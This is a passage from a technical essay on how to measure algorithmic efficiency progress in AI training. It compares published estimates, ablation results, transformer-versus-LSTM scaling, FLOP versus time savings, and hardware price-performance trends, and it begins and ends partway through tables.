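| AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the nonlinear function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm, a simpler normalisation | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

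Even these modest gains don't multiply. Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once to approximate the transformer of 2017. Multiplying the losses from reverting each one separately gives a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the measured loss was 1.33-fold based on their fitted curves, or 2.7-fold based on individual training runs. Modern components probably suit each other, so a single old component reduces efficiency more in a new model than it did in its original setting. Multiplying published gains will therefore overstate the total. The published gains also tend to be too high, since Gundlach and colleagues found that papers introducing a technique reported larger gains than later comparisons did.

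They took a gain of at most 2x from earlier work for mixture-of-experts models, which were hard to test at this size. They left out tokenizers, although one study found that an inefficient tokenizer can raise training cost by 68 percent.

These experiments counted FLOPs with a profiler and, like the other methods, ignored time. According to the study that introduced it, RMSNorm cut running time by between 7 and 64 percent, but its gain in the table is only 9 percent. Gundlach and colleagues note that their measure also misses FlashAttention's savings in time and energy. In the earlier FP8 example, the faster number format would even appear slightly less efficient, because all three methods would miss its 1.54-fold speedup and count its 5 percent of extra FLOPs. A fused kernel or a faster format can lower measured F only by changing the loss or by making a different model practical.

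### A gain that grows with scale

The small innovations leave most of the measured progress unexplained, so Gundlach and colleagues turned to the architecture itself. Before transformers, the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. The team trained both kinds at many sizes on the same web text. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. After subtracting an estimated loss floor of 1.9, they fitted a power law to the best results of each:

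transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 / F^0.093

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 / F^0.067

The transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal gives the number of FLOPs an LSTM would need to match a transformer that uses F FLOPs. The ratio of the LSTM's FLOPs to the transformer's grows in proportion to F^0.39, so each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies this ratio by about 2.4.

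| Transformer's training compute (FLOPs) | Gain over an LSTM, from the fitted curves |
|---|---|
| 10^15 | 6 |
| 10^17 | 37 |
| 10^19 | 220 |
| 10^22 | 3,200 |

A gain is scale-dependent if its size changes with the amount of compute. At a loss of 5.3, the team measured a gain of 6 to 8, depending on the version of the paper, and at a loss of 4.4, a gain of 26. The last two rows of the table are extrapolations.

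The efficiency gain from changing how developers divided compute between model size and data also depended on scale. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any extra compute for larger models, with N growing as compute to the power 0.73. The Chinchilla study found that N and D should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate the savings from switching to the newer rule, without training any models. They found almost no savings at 10^19 FLOPs, where the two rules happen to agree, but a reduction in required compute by a factor of 3.4 at 10^22 and 7.3 at 10^23. This gain did not require a better network architecture.

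The paper's abstract gives a total of 6,930 for 2012 to 2023, as does the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026. The sensitivity analysis in the paper's latest version uses 3,360 as its central value for the compute of 2023. The lower number is the better one to use because it agrees with the fitted curves above. The twofold difference may come from the allowance for mixture-of-experts models. A third figure, 21,400, refers to the larger training runs of 2025. On a logarithmic scale, the move to transformers and the Chinchilla correction account for 91 percent of that total.

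These totals mean little without a stated amount of compute. The paper's figure for 2025, 2 × 10^23 FLOPs, follows a trend across notable models and is far below the compute used in the largest runs. At the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs used to train Llama 3.1 405B, the same curves would imply a gain of about 80,000-fold over an LSTM.

Such extrapolations are fragile because the LSTM's slope rests on only about one order of magnitude of compute. By the 6ND rule, the largest LSTM run used about 10^17 FLOPs, and the curves were fitted only to results from 10^16 upwards. The central estimate extends the slope by five more orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, while holding the losses at 10^16 FLOPs fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The team also acknowledges that better-tuned LSTMs might scale better than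 theirs did. Outside evidence is mixed. A 2021 study of speech models also found a steeper curve for transformers, while a 2022 study that included mixed LSTM-transformer designs found little difference in how architectures benefit from more data.

The description "scale-invariant" is also based on a narrow range of scales. The fitted exponent was 0.089 for the 2017-style transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Over seven orders of magnitude of compute, that small difference would roughly double the modern recipe's advantage.

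Gundlach and colleagues compare their totals with a factor of 22,000 from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. Their latest estimate is lower by a factor of about 6.5, and the gap could reflect better data, tokenizers or many small innovations. The gap may be wider, since halving the required FLOPs every eight months for a full eleven years would give a factor of about 93,000.

### How growing compute can look like new algorithms

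Suppose a developer trains the same transformer recipe every year with 4.2 times as much compute, the growth rate that Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models. The recipe's advantage over an LSTM grows every year, by about 63 percent according to their paper and about 75 percent according to the rounded constants above, but the recipe shows no improvement over last year's transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) describes how an analyst who keeps the old reference point mistakes the widening gap for a steady stream of new inventions.

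The same constants show how much progress can be wrongly credited to algorithms. If the gain over an LSTM grows as compute to the power 0.39, effective compute (physical compute times that gain) grows as compute to the power 1.39. The usual split then assigns 0.39/1.39, or 28 percent, of the logarithmic progress to algorithms, in a period when the developer changed only the budget. A regression on dates would find the same pattern, because budgets rose steadily with time.

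The invention of the transformer made this growth possible, so crediting it to algorithms is partly right. But the gain would stop if compute stopped growing, and a forecast that treats it as a separate trend would miss this. Small developers benefit much less than large ones because the change of architecture reduces the required FLOPs by a factor of 6 at a scale of 10^15 FLOPs and by much more at 10^23.

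### Faster estimates since 2023

More recent studies measure progress by benchmark scores and mostly find higher rates. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for 179 models. They assumed

capability = k × ln(F) + b

where k is the value of extra compute and b is the quality of the recipe. To estimate k, they compared models that Meta had trained at different sizes with one recipe, which gave an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Holding capability fixed, the required FLOPs therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), about 6, each year.

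Because k is in the exponent, small differences in it greatly change the implied rate. The estimates of k came from three families of four models each. The second Llama family had a k of 0.20, which implied a rate of about 4 a year, while Llama 3.1 had a k of 0.12, which implied about 20. The full range of rates runs from 1 to 50. The formula also assumes that k is constant, which rules out scale-dependent gains.

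*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses a simpler method. For each level on a published index of model capability, Scher found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line through them. The median slope across levels was a 16-fold reduction per year, and his weighted average was 60-fold. These figures measure catch-up progress, the fall in the training compute needed to match what another model has already done. Overall, he expects a reduction of about 20-fold per year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

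Fitting a trend line to only a few models can produce absurd estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly rate held for a year, the compute required for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

| Estimate | Coverage | Yearly fall in F | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | – |
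| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language-model pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 1.5–64× on updated data |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Identified innovations, 2012–2023 | 2.1–2.2× | – |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3× | 2–40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining, by benchmark score | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | Catch-up, including post-training, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× around a guess of 20× |
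| Anson Ho's guess for Epoch AI, 2026 | All training | 10× | 2–50× |

The ranges are 95 percent intervals for the two 2024–2025 pretraining rows with a central estimate of 3, and 80 percent intervals for the last two rows. Anson Ho says his own guess might change from day to day. He also doubts that architectures have changed enough to explain a 10-fold yearly gain. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and whose architecture doesn't look that different.

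Similar estimates can measure different things. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes lists three published rates with halving times of 6 to 8 months, one of them a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Two are for training, but the third is for the cost of running models, and Byrnes attributes most of that fall in cost to distillation.

### Better data and uncounted teachers

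The studies differ in how much of the gain from better data they count. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same text, so their experiments exclude that gain. Ho and colleagues, in their 2024 study, counted better data only to the extent that it helped a model predict Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank. Benchmark-based estimates also include gains from data chosen to improve the tested skills, and any gains from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. Some of the jump from 3-fold to 6- or 20-fold a year therefore probably comes from counting more kinds of improvement.

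Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data accounts for most algorithmic progress. Developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about, and they spend billions of dollars on it. He adds that new architectures and optimizers have recently begun to contribute more than they did between 2022 and 2024.

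*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes an experiment that paired each of seven model recipes, one for each year from 2019 to 2025, with each of seven public text collections from the same years. The experiment scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOPs, the newest data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and the newest model recipe gave 3.7.

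Multiplied together, these come to 44. But the experiment's estimate for a model with both the newest recipe and the newest data was 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. As in the ablation experiments, combining separate gains exaggerates the total. The write-up describes the two effects as mostly independent because adding them explains 88 percent of the variation in benchmark scores, but they evidently aren't independent when measured as compute multipliers.

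The dominance of data may also be specific to small models. They have little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality than with many repeats of a small, clean collection. Gundlach and colleagues cite a larger comparison, at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOPs, in which most common web collections were within a factor of 3 of each other, although the researchers who ran it claimed a factor of 10 for their own collection.

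Distillation makes a recipe look efficient for a different reason. A small student model learns from the outputs of a large teacher, but the usual FLOP count includes only the student's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 3 percent of the compute, an apparent gain of about 33-fold. If training BERT took 100 units of compute, training the student took only 3, but producing it took 103 in total. The gain becomes real when many students share a teacher. With 50 students, each one's total is 5 units, 2 for its share of the teacher's training and 3 for its own, which is a 20-fold gain. The same problem arises when a larger model generates synthetic training data.

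Distillation helps developers catch up far more than it advances the frontier, because a developer trying to surpass the best existing model has no better model to distill from. Ho and colleagues therefore removed distilled models from their 2025 estimate. That correction only works for models known to be distilled, and Anson Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3 was partly distilled from the larger GPT-4.5.

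## Changes that alter both factors at once

The methods for measuring F count FLOPs, not time. This does little harm when an innovation changes only F, because time and cost fall in the same proportion as FLOPs. But many important advances change both F and throughput, sometimes in opposite directions.

Take two recipes that reach the same loss on the same chips, and define each saving as the old amount divided by the new one. Then

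time saving = FLOP saving × (new useful FLOP/s / old useful FLOP/s)

The realised share measures how much of a FLOP saving turns into saved time:

realised share = log(time saving) / log(FLOP saving)

The share is 1 if run time falls by the same factor as FLOPs, 0 if run time is unchanged, and negative if the run takes longer. It exceeds 1 if the new recipe also raises useful FLOP/s. The share is undefined for a pure throughput gain such as FlashAttention, because the FLOP saving is a factor of 1, whose logarithm is 0.

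### Fewer FLOPs without a faster network

Computer vision researchers met this problem early because they routinely compared networks by FLOP count. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) ranked image classifiers by FLOPs, parameters and speed in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, and found that the order depended on the measure. EfficientNets, which had been optimised for FLOPs, were among the most accurate networks for their FLOP count, but on a V100 they processed images more slowly than RegNets with a similar count. An EfficientNet set the record in Hernandez and Brown's study, so the 44-fold fall in FLOPs since AlexNet probably overstates the time saved on a given chip.

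Depth is one cause of the mismatch between FLOPs and speed. Layers run one after another, so a deep, narrow network can be slower than a shallow, wide one with the same FLOPs. Another cause is small matrices. Dehghani and colleagues cite a technique that replaces a large matrix with several smaller ones. It can cut FLOPs by 75 percent and still run more slowly, because GPU software handles one large multiplication better than several small ones.

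Time can also fall faster than FLOPs. When a vision transformer divided its images into 16-pixel squares instead of 8-pixel ones, FLOPs fell 4.5-fold and time per image fell 5.5-fold. Going from 16 to 32 pixels cut FLOPs 4.0-fold but time only 3.3-fold. (Accuracy changes with the size of the squares, so these aren't savings at fixed quality.)

### The Transformer and the parallel chip

An LSTM processes tokens one at a time because each step depends on its summary of the text so far. A transformer in training processes every position at once, since the whole text is already available. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* that the number of operations that must happen in sequence grows with the length of the text in a recurrent network but stays constant in self-attention.

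The roofline rule shows how much this can raise a GPU's throughput. Suppose a layer has a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 parameters in 16 bits, and the batch holds 64 texts of 1,024 tokens. The LSTM multiplies the matrix by 64 tokens, one from each text, then repeats this for the next position. The matrix takes up 34 MB, slightly more than the H100's small memory holds, so the chip reads it again for each position. The LSTM therefore performs 62 FLOPs per byte, which limits it to 208 trillion FLOP/s, or 21 percent of peak. The transformer multiplies the matrix by all 65,536 tokens together, at about 2,000 FLOPs per byte, so it is limited only by the chip's peak rate. Even with equal FLOPs, it could finish this multiplication 4.8 times as fast. Larger batches would narrow the gap, as would splitting the matrix over several chips so that each piece stays in the small memory.

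The Transformer also lowers F, by an amount that grows with the scale of training, so its realised share can exceed 1. Published figures don't always separate the two effects. Sanderson and colleagues credit the Transformer with a compute-equivalent gain of at least 20 because it used 3.3 × 10^18 training FLOPs to match a translation system that had used 7.7 × 10^19. But the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer estimated those FLOPs by multiplying each system's training time by the number of GPUs and an assumed speed per GPU. The ratio therefore measures GPU time and already includes any gain from parallelism. It also provides little evidence about LSTMs, because the older system was an ensemble of convolutional networks.

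Chips have changed to suit the Transformer. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that some of these changes don't show up in peak FLOP/s per dollar. If so, a hardware trend based on that measure would not include them.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many parts, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The chips still have to store and update all the experts.

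*OLMoE* (2024) reports a controlled comparison, on 128 H100s, between a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model that used 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters for each token. The mixture-of-experts model matched the dense model's final performance after about a third of the tokens, and so about a third of the FLOPs. However, it processed only 23,600 tokens per second per GPU, compared with the dense model's 37,500. It therefore reached that performance about 1.9 times as fast (3 × 23,600 / 37,500), and the realised share of the FLOP-efficiency gain was log 1.9 / log 3, or 0.58.

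Part of the loss comes from memory traffic. A 16-bit parameter takes 2 bytes to read and is used in 2 FLOPs per token, so its FLOPs per byte equal the number of tokens processed per read. An H100 needs about 295 tokens per read to be compute-bound, ignoring the traffic of the tokens themselves. If each token uses 4 of 64 experts, an average expert processes one token in 16, so the batch needs about 4,700 tokens to give each expert 295. When the experts are on different chips, tokens also have to travel to them and back.

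The throughput loss depends heavily on software, as Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) show in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*. Their earlier software worked like ZeRO-3 and gathered each layer's full set of experts for every microbatch, so adding experts meant moving more data for the same useful arithmetic. In a test with eight layers on eight B300s, throughput fell as the number of experts grew, even though the FLOPs per token barely changed. Their new software leaves the experts in place and sends the tokens to them, and kept most of the dense model's throughput. The test changed several components at once, so it can't show which one helped most.

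That test measured speed without training to a target loss, so it doesn't give a realised share. To show how much software matters, Tao and colleagues assume a mixture-of-experts model that needs half the FLOPs of a dense model, and calculate the time saved with poor and with good software.

| Comparison with a dense model | FLOP saving | Time saving | Realised share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OLMoE*, measured | about 3 | 1.9 | 0.58 |
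| Tao and colleagues, assumed, poor software | 2 | 1.08 | 0.11 |
| Tao and colleagues, assumed, good software | 2 | 1.67 | 0.74 |

Their full-size tests, on models with 13 billion to 1.2 trillion parameters, reached an MFU of 34 to 40 percent against the 16-bit peak. This is close to the 41 percent that Meta reported for the dense Llama 3.1, which suggests that good software can avoid much of the penalty. But the tests sent tokens to experts at random, which balances the load better than a real router does, and the largest model needed 8-bit arithmetic to reach this range.

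The problem is also getting harder. The ratio of total parameters to parameters used for each token rose from 18 in DeepSeek-V3 to 33 in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Operations that take longer as the total number of parameters grows therefore have less useful arithmetic to overlap with.

The FLOP saving is still real. Du, Gunter and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting MoE and Dense Speed-Accuracy Comparisons for LLM Training*, argued that comparing models by FLOPs favours mixture-of-experts models, so they compared models by time per training step instead. The mixtures still outperformed dense models at all three sizes tested.

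The choice of router can also move F and throughput in opposite directions. If each expert picks a fixed number of tokens, every expert gets the same amount of work, and *OLMoE* reports 29,400 tokens per second per GPU, compared with 24,400 when each token picks its experts. But the slower design gave better results for the same number of tokens, and the team chose it.

### Sparse attention and Muon

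Sparse attention has each token attend to only some of the earlier tokens. In one early design, the number grows with the square root of the text length, so at 65,536 tokens each token attends to a few hundred others instead of tens of thousands.

Whether sparse attention saves time depends on which tokens it keeps. Suppose a kernel processes keys in blocks of 128, and each query attends to 4,096 of the 65,536 keys. If those keys fill 32 whole blocks, the kernel can skip the other 480 and do a sixteenth of the work. If they are spread evenly through the text, every block contains eight of them and the kernel can't skip any. The theoretical FLOP count is the same in both cases. Methods designed around the chip therefore select whole blocks, even where choosing tokens individually might lower the loss more.

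Sanderson and colleagues cite a 9-fold speedup of the forward pass and a 6-fold speedup of the backward pass for a sparse method from 2025, and convert these into a compute-equivalent gain of about 7. But the speedups measure time saved, which comes from both skipped arithmetic and a better kernel. If they apply only to the attention step, the gain for a whole run is smaller. In the earlier network of width 8,192, it would be about 5 percent at 4,096 tokens and 1.7-fold at 65,536 if attention were already as efficient as the rest of the network.

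Their estimate for an older sparse model counts part of the saving twice. They multiply a twofold saving in parameters by a 2.4-fold saving in time per step to get 4.8, but each step was faster partly because the model had fewer parameters.

An optimizer can reduce the number of training steps by doing more computation in each one. Muon, a recent alternative to AdamW, keeps a running average of the gradients for each matrix of parameters. It then puts that average through about five rounds of matrix multiplication, which make the update similarly strong in all directions. For a square matrix of width W, each round takes three multiplications of 2W³ FLOPs each, so five rounds take 30W³. Training the matrix on a batch of b tokens otherwise takes 6W²b FLOPs, so the rounds add a fraction 5W/b. At a width of 8,192, they add 1 percent for a batch of 4 million tokens but 41 percent for a batch of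 100,000.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that Muon reached the target loss in three quarters of the steps, and each step took 5 percent longer because of the extra arithmetic and communication. The saving in F would be 1.33, the time saving 1.27 and the realised share 0.83. A FLOP count alone would miss the difference between the two savings, since the 6ND rule leaves out the optimizer. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark for automated research on language models, also leaves it out, counting only the FLOPs of the forward and backward passes.

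### Gains that make a run possible

Some techniques save memory without making an existing run cheaper. They are enabling gains, valuable because they make larger models or longer texts practical.

Recomputation is the clearest example. When Tao and colleagues recomputed every block of layers, peak memory fell by about a quarter and throughput by about a fifth. On chips with 80 GB of memory, a developer whose model needs 70 GB would gain nothing and train for 25 percent longer. A model that needs 100 GB would need only about 75 GB with recomputation, so it could be trained on those chips.

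An enabling gain can still enter the cost identity through the model it permits. Suppose the largest model that fits without recomputation needs 9 × 10^23 FLOPs to reach the target loss, because its small size means it needs much more data. A larger model, which fits only with recomputation, needs 6 × 10^23. F falls by a factor of 1.5 and throughput falls by a fifth, so training is 1.2 times faster overall. An analyst who tested recomputation on the smaller model would have measured only the slowdown.

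Muon also has a small enabling effect. In Tao and colleagues' software, AdamW stores two 32-bit running averages per parameter and Muon stores one, so Muon uses 40 GB less memory across the cluster for every 10 billion parameters.

Techniques that make longer texts practical are harder to value. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes puts them in their own category and considers them very important, but can't quantify their effect. One is multi-query attention, in which all the heads share a single set of keys and values. It saved a lot of memory but made models somewhat worse, and later designs recovered most of the lost quality. On a test that requires reading a very long document, an old recipe may be unable to reach the target score with any amount of compute, which leaves the compute-equivalent gain undefined. The same technique might show no gain on a test with short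 questions.

### The interaction term

When a change of algorithm is worth more on new hardware, separate measurements of the two don't multiply to the total. The LSTM example shows why. From the A100 to the H100, peak FLOP/s rose 3.2-fold, but *MLSYSIM* gives a rise in memory bandwidth only from 2 to 3.35 trillion bytes per second. The new chip therefore helps the transformer's multiplication, which peak FLOP/s limits, more than the LSTM's, which bandwidth limits. With equal FLOPs, the roofline speeds relative to the LSTM on an A100 are:

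| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| One position at a time (LSTM) | 1 | 1.7 |
| All positions at once (transformer) | 2.5 | 8.0 |

Write h for the gain from new hardware alone, a for the gain from the new algorithm alone, and g for the gain from both. The interaction term is

i = g / (h × a)

which here is 8.0 / (1.7 × 2.5), or about 1.9. Taking logarithms gives log g = log h + log a + log i, so the last term belongs to neither change alone. As in the FP8 example, whichever change comes second gets the credit for the whole interaction.

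| Order | Gain credited to hardware | Gain credited to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware first | 1.7 (25%) | 4.8 (75%) |
| Algorithm first | 3.2 (56%) | 2.5 (44%) |
| Average of both orders | 2.3 (40%) | 3.5 (60%) |

The percentages are shares of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The factors in each row multiply to the same eightfold gain, but hardware's share is a quarter in one order and more than half in the other. Averaging the two orders on that scale gives h × √i for hardware and a × √i for the algorithm, which splits the interaction equally. With two factors, these averages are the Shapley values that Epoch AI uses.

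The interaction term can also be below 1, when two changes address the same bottleneck. Memory traffic limits standard attention on an H100 to about 210 trillion FLOP/s, while a fused kernel is limited by the chip's peak of 989 trillion. Doubling the memory bandwidth would double the limit for standard attention but leave the fused kernel's limit unchanged. The hardware gain h is therefore 2, the kernel gain a is 4.7, and the combined gain g is also 4.7, so the interaction term i is 0.5. An analyst who counted the kernel first would attribute no gain to the extra bandwidth.

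The formula fails for enabling gains. If the old algorithm can't run on the old hardware, the speed for that combination is zero, so the ratios and their logarithms are undefined.

### The SAT-solver time leap

Few researchers have tried to fill all four cells, because it means getting old programs to run on new machines and new programs to run on old ones. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, did this for programs that decide whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. They ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on both a Pentium III computer from 1999 and a Xeon server from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

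| Problems solved | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| **Old solvers, total** | **158** | **240** |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCal (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| **New solvers, total** | **281** | **573** |

Fichte and colleagues compared new solvers on the old computer, which solved 281 problems, with old solvers on the new computer, which solved 240. They concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. But this comparison uses only two of the four combinations of solvers and computer. Better hardware alone added 82 problems and better solvers alone added 123, while the two together added 415, so the remaining 210, about half of the improvement, required both.

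Since these are counts of problems, not speeds, it makes sense to add them instead of multiplying. Hardware is credited with 82 of the 415 problems, or 20 percent, if it changes first, and with 292, or 70 percent, if it changes second. The average of the two orders is 45 percent for hardware and 55 percent for algorithms. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) cites the study as showing that hardware accounts for half of the progress, which is close to the average but omits the range from 20 to 70 percent.

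Some solvers' performance depends closely on the machine. MapleSat19 was the best of the six on the new computer and the worst of the three modern solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it for modern hardware. Grasp, by contrast, solved only three more problems on the new computer than on the old one, although the machines were two decades apart.

Several design choices affect the split. The new solvers on the new computer solved 573 of a possible 600 problems, so harder problems might have revealed a larger interaction. Every solver ran on a single core with at most 512 MB of memory, which left much of the new machine idle and probably understates the hardware's contribution. Neural networks have gained far more from parallel hardware, so the 45 percent doesn't necessarily apply to them. Both computers ran modern operating systems and compilers,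 so the comparison excludes any gains from those.

Even a complete two-by-two table takes the new algorithm as given. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, points out that faster hardware also lets researchers run more experiments, which helps them find better algorithms. The solvers of 2019 might not have existed if their developers had still been testing ideas on a Pentium III, and the table can't assign credit for this effect, whichever order the hardware and algorithm changes are counted in.

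## What hardware and compute trends already include

Experiments like the SAT-solver study are rare, so most estimates of AI progress combine two published trends: how fast chips improve and how fast training compute grows. Both trends already include some throughput gains but not others, depending on how analysts construct them.

### Choosing the chips, the format and the price

The choice of number format can change a hardware trend more than anything else. NVIDIA introduced the V100 in 2017 and the B200 in 2024, and the peaks listed earlier for these two chips give three different growth rates:

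| Format compared | V100 (trillion FLOP/s) | B200 (trillion FLOP/s) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 on general-purpose units | 15.7 | 75 | 25% |
| 16-bit on tensor cores | 125 | 2,250 | 51% |
| Shortest floating-point format on each chip's tensor cores | 125 (16-bit) | 9,000 (4-bit) | 84% |

Vendors' headline figures usually refer to the lowest precision a chip supports (*FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, 2026). An analyst who copies the headline figure for each generation therefore gets something like the last row, which combines gains from faster circuits with gains from lower precision.

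Epoch AI separates growth in peak rates within a number format from gains from switching to shorter formats. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) found that 16-bit peak rates rose 36 percent a year. Epoch AI's 2023 study of 47 chips had found the same doubling time for FP32. Switching to a shorter format gives a developer a one-time gain, which the 2023 study reports separately as a multiple of the chip's own FP32 rate. The multiple averages 8 for 16-bit tensor arithmetic and is about 5 for TF32, 13 for 8-bit integers and 18 for 4-bit integers.

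A price-performance trend also depends on how price is measured, and Epoch AI's method has changed over time. The 2023 study spread a chip's release price over two years, or used cloud rent minus an assumed profit margin. An older series used an eighth of the price of an eight-GPU server, which includes the server's internal networking. The newest series uses the price of the chip alone. All three methods adjust for inflation. The middle rate below comes from *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024).

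| Edition | Measure of performance | Price | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | FP32 peak | Release price or cloud rent | 39% |
| 2024 | Performance of leading data-centre GPUs | Share of a server | about 30% |
| Newest, covering 2023 to 2025 | Peak rate × bits per number | Chip alone | 49% |

The newest series, from Epoch AI, also differs by counting all AI chips sold rather than only the best chip of each year. It divides the total performance of the chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. On a scale where an H100 at its 2025 price scores 1, the average was about 0.9 in early 2023 and 2.3 in late 2025, when NVIDIA's GB300 accounted for more than half of the spending.

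The 49 percent annual growth rate has a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent and corresponds to a doubling every 1.7 years. This estimate isn't good evidence that the long-run trend has sped up. Price-performance grew 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. The series covers 12 quarters and one major change of chip generation, and calculating growth from only the first and last quarters gives about 40 percent a year.

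Prices and purchasing also affect the result. The H100's score rose from 0.80 to 1.00 without any change in the chip because, by Epoch AI's estimates, its price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 while other prices rose. Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9, partly because Google pays its manufacturing partners' price, which doesn't include NVIDIA's profit margin. A shift in spending towards TPUs would raise the average even if no chip got faster.

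Multiplying a chip's peak rate by the number of bits is meant to make number formats comparable. The H100's peak rate doubles when the number of bits halves, so the product is about 15,800 trillion at both 16 and 8 bits.

The adjustment works less well for the GB300. Its 4-bit rate is three times its 8-bit rate, so its bit-weighted performance is 1.5 times as high at 4 bits as at 8. The GB300 scores about a third more per dollar than the GB200, although the two have similar 16-bit peaks. Epoch AI doesn't specify which format it used for each chip, but the faster 4-bit circuits would explain the difference. If they do, some of the recent growth in price-performance helps only developers who can train in 4 bits.

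All of these trends use peak rates, so they don't include gains from better kernels, such as FlashAttention, or from better use of a cluster. They can also overstate the benefit of a new chip, because memory-bound operations speed up only as memory bandwidth increases, and bandwidth grew more slowly, doubling about every four years in the 2023 study.

### Dense and sparse peaks

NVIDIA's datasheet lists the H100's 16-bit peak as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s "with sparsity", twice the dense figure of 989 trillion. The higher figure assumes that two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero. The tensor cores skip the multiplications by zero and finish in half the time, but the higher figure still includes the skipped operations. Ordinary training can't use this mode.

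The figure is easy to misread because 1,979 trillion is also the H100's dense 8-bit peak. Using it for a 16-bit run would halve the calculated utilization, so Llama 3.1's MFU of 41 percent would appear as about 20 percent. It would also overstate growth between GPU generations. NVIDIA introduced the sparse mode with the A100, so the V100 has only a dense peak, and comparing that with the H100's sparse peak makes an eightfold gain over five years look sixteenfold and raises the calculated yearly growth rate from 51 to 74 percent.

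The 2023 study uses dense throughput figures. The newest price-performance series evidently does too, since its published performance-per-dollar figures match the H100's peak dense throughput divided by $26,000.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

Developers often don't publish how much compute they used, so analysts estimate it from other published details. They can count operations with the 6ND rule, or multiply the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak rate and an assumed utilization.

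In *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, Epoch AI prefers to estimate training compute by counting operations when enough information is available, because estimates based on hardware usually require a guess about utilization. In 2022, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended assuming 30 percent utilization for language models and 40 percent for other models. Epoch AI now gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large distributed runs.

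Its example of a hardware estimate is iGPT-L, an image model that OpenAI trained for about 2,500 V100-days. OpenAI didn't state the number format, so Epoch AI assumes 16 bits, which gives a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s, and 30 percent utilization:

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOPs

If utilization was 50 percent, the figure would be 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP. If the run used FP32 on the general-purpose units, whose peak is 15.7 trillion FLOP per second, it would be 1.0 × 10^21, an eighth of the estimate. The gap would probably be smaller, since a run usually achieves a larger share of a lower peak. For MedBERT, another model trained on a V100, Epoch AI thinks the unknown number format could change the estimate by a factor of four.

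A constant error doesn't affect a growth rate. If every estimate in a series is 60 percent too high, the trend has the same slope. Errors that change over time do affect it, and they depend on the method. Suppose the developer of the invented run keeps 1,000 chips busy for 1,000 hours each year and spends any extra speed on more training tokens. Between one year and the next, it makes one of four changes:

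| Change | Growth in compute, counted from parameters and tokens | Growth in compute, estimated from hardware with a fixed utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization doubles | 2× | none |
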